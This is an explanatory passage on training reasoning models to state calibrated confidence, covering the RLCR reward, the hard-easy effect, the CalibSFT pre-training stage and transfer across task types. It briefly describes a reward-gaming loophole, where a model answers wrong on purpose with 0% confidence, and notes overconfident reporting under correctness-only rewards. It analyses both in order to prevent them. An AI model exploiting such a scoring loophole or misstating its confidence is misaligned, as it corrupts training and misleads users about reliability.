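Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program checks each one, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, accurate confidence earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence and called the method RLCR:

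reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns 0 − 0.81 = −0.81. If p is the model's true chance of being right, the average reward works out as

average reward = p² − (confidence − p)²

The penalty is zero only when confidence equals p. The table shows the average reward on a hard question, which the model has a 40% chance of answering correctly, and on an easy one, where its chance is 90%.

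| Stated confidence | Hard question (p = 40%) | Easy question (p = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 40% | **0.16** | 0.56 |
| 65% | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −0.09 | **0.81** |
| 100% | −0.20 | 0.80 |

A model that always wrote 65% would have an ECE of zero on an equal mix of these questions, but it would receive about 0.06 less reward per question than a model that wrote 40% on the hard ones and 90% on the easy ones. The reward therefore favours confidence that varies with difficulty.

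The correctness term stops the model from getting a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which would work with the penalty alone. With both terms, that strategy earns 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p² on average. The same protection fails for some other scoring rules. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of being correct earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

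Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs to vary how much information was missing. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including mathematics and trivia.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE | Six other sets: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
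| None (base model) | 39.7% / 53 | 53.3% / 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% / 37 | 53.9% / 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 3 | 56.2% / 21 |

With the correctness-only reward, accuracy and ECE again add up to about 100, so the model stated nearly 100% confidence on everything. RLCR almost eliminated ECE on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but ECE was still 21 points on the other datasets. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error is often still high outside the training domain.

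They also tested whether the improvement came from the reward or from extra reasoning, since the RLCR model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The reward mattered far more. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 3 to 9 points. Prompting the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 37 to 34.

### Why confidence stays high during training

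Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that RLCR can leave a large hard-easy effect. After they trained Qwen3-8B with it on mathematics problems, the model got 90.8% right on MATH-500 and 51.8% on the harder MinervaMath, a drop of 39.1 points. Its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 points, from about 84.5% to 74.8%, a slope of 0.25 relative to accuracy. It was about 6 points underconfident on MATH-500 and 23 points overconfident on MinervaMath.

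They trace the problem to the confidence prior, their term for the confidence figures that models use before this training starts. Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B each answered every problem in a mathematics set ten times. Fewer than 5% of the responses had confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also had high confidence.

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so a value that the model rarely uses gets little training. Each confidence value has a score in the output layer, and the gradient sets how far training moves that score:

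gradient = chance of writing the value × (average reward for the value − current average reward)

Suppose the true chance of success on a question is 40%, and the model writes 90% in 98 of 100 responses and 40% in the other two. The confidence part of the reward averages −0.49 for writing 90% and −0.24 for writing 40%, so the overall average is −0.485. The gradient for 40% is how often the model writes it times how far its reward exceeds the overall average, 0.02 × 0.245, or about 0.005. If the model wrote each figure half the time, the gradient would be 0.5 × 0.125, or about 0.063, 13 times larger. Writing 40% gets a higher average reward than writing 90% in both cases, but when the model rarely writes 40%, training makes it more common only slowly.

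The argument shows that change is slow but doesn't rule it out. ECE fell during training with RLCR and two similar methods, but AUROC also fell, from 71–74% to 64–68%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models moved probability among a few common values to get the average right, without learning which answers deserved low confidence.

### Teaching low confidence first

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program checks the answers. Each response then gets a new confidence figure:

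target = ½ × success rate on the question + ½ × correctness of the response

The training target for confidence is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's correctness, scored as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, its success rate is 40%, so the target is 70% for each right answer and 20% for each wrong one. Across all attempts, these targets average 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40%, which matches the success rate. The model learns how hard the question is from the success rate, and it learns to tell good attempts from bad ones from the correctness term. Because the two terms have equal weight, a wrong answer never gets a higher target than a right one, even on a different question.

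The model solved many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0% or 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore chose an equal number of responses for each target value. They trained the model to imitate the reasoning only from correct responses, but the confidence targets from all of the chosen responses. The table shows the ECE of Qwen3-8B after RLCR, with and without the extra stage.

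| Benchmark | Accuracy, without / with | ECE without CalibSFT | ECE with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95% / 95% | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91% / 90% | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 63% / 63% | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| TriviaQA | 55% / 55% | 23.3 | 10.7 |
| MinervaMath | 52% / 52% | 23.1 | 12.0 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 32% / 42% | 29.1 | 7.8 |
| Natural Questions | 23% / 24% | 52.4 | 30.9 |

CalibSFT reduced calibration error at both ends of the difficulty range. The remaining errors imply a confidence slope of at least 0.58 from MATH-500 to MinervaMath, compared with 0.25 without CalibSFT. Calibration remained poor on Natural Questions, so the hard-easy effect persists on the hardest factual questions.

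Without the reinforcement learning that follows, the supervised stage left the model with an ECE of 31 points on GSM8K, compared with 3 for the untrained model. Accuracy was 95%, so nearly all of this error was underconfidence. A likely cause is that the training data has an equal number of responses for each confidence target, so its average confidence is about 50%, which is far too low for easy problems.

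Wang and colleagues also tested having the model answer only when its confidence was above a threshold chosen to keep the error rate below a limit. With a 10% limit on the mathematics benchmarks, the RLCR model could answer 31% of questions without CalibSFT and 63% with it. With a 20% limit on the other benchmarks, CalibSFT raised the share from zero to 20%.

### Success rates as a training target

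The success rate in the CalibSFT target measures difficulty by the model's own accuracy. Grouping test questions this way creates a false hard-easy effect, but the measure is still a legitimate training target because luck affects training differently.

Suppose the model has a true 70% chance on each of many similar questions. Over 50 attempts, luck typically moves the success rate by about 6 points, so some questions score 76% and others 64%. Nothing in the questions explains the difference, so a model that learns general patterns will average out the luck during training and settle on 70%, which is correct. But grouping test questions by success rates measured this way tends to put lucky questions in the high groups and unlucky ones in the low groups.

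This depends on the model not memorising the rate for each question, which testing on new questions can check. The rates are also measured before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more accurate, so it also has to correct the targets. And the model can't learn from success rates to recognise difficulty that leaves no sign in the question or in its own reasoning.

Wang and colleagues trained models with different mixtures of correctness and success rate, and their results support using success rates. Without the reinforcement learning stage, the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness on the mathematics benchmarks was 0.32 with correctness alone, 0.20 with the success rate alone and 0.18 with equal weights.

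### Transfer to other kinds of task

Training a model to judge its confidence on one kind of question may not teach it to do so on another. *Confidence is Not Universal*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, separates reasoning tasks from retrieval tasks, which depend on finding or copying information. Confidence training on one task carried over to others in the same family, but training on retrieval tasks made calibration and accuracy worse on reasoning tasks. Supervised training transferred between the families when the model had separate measures for doubt about its reasoning and doubt about whether it had found the right evidence.

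This partly conflicts with the RLCR results, in which training on HotpotQA, largely a retrieval task, improved average calibration on six other datasets that included mathematics. Calibration could still have worsened on some of those datasets, or reinforcement learning may transfer better than supervised training. *Confidence is Not Universal* also found that, on reasoning tasks, confidence training made the length of a model's reasoning depend on its confidence.
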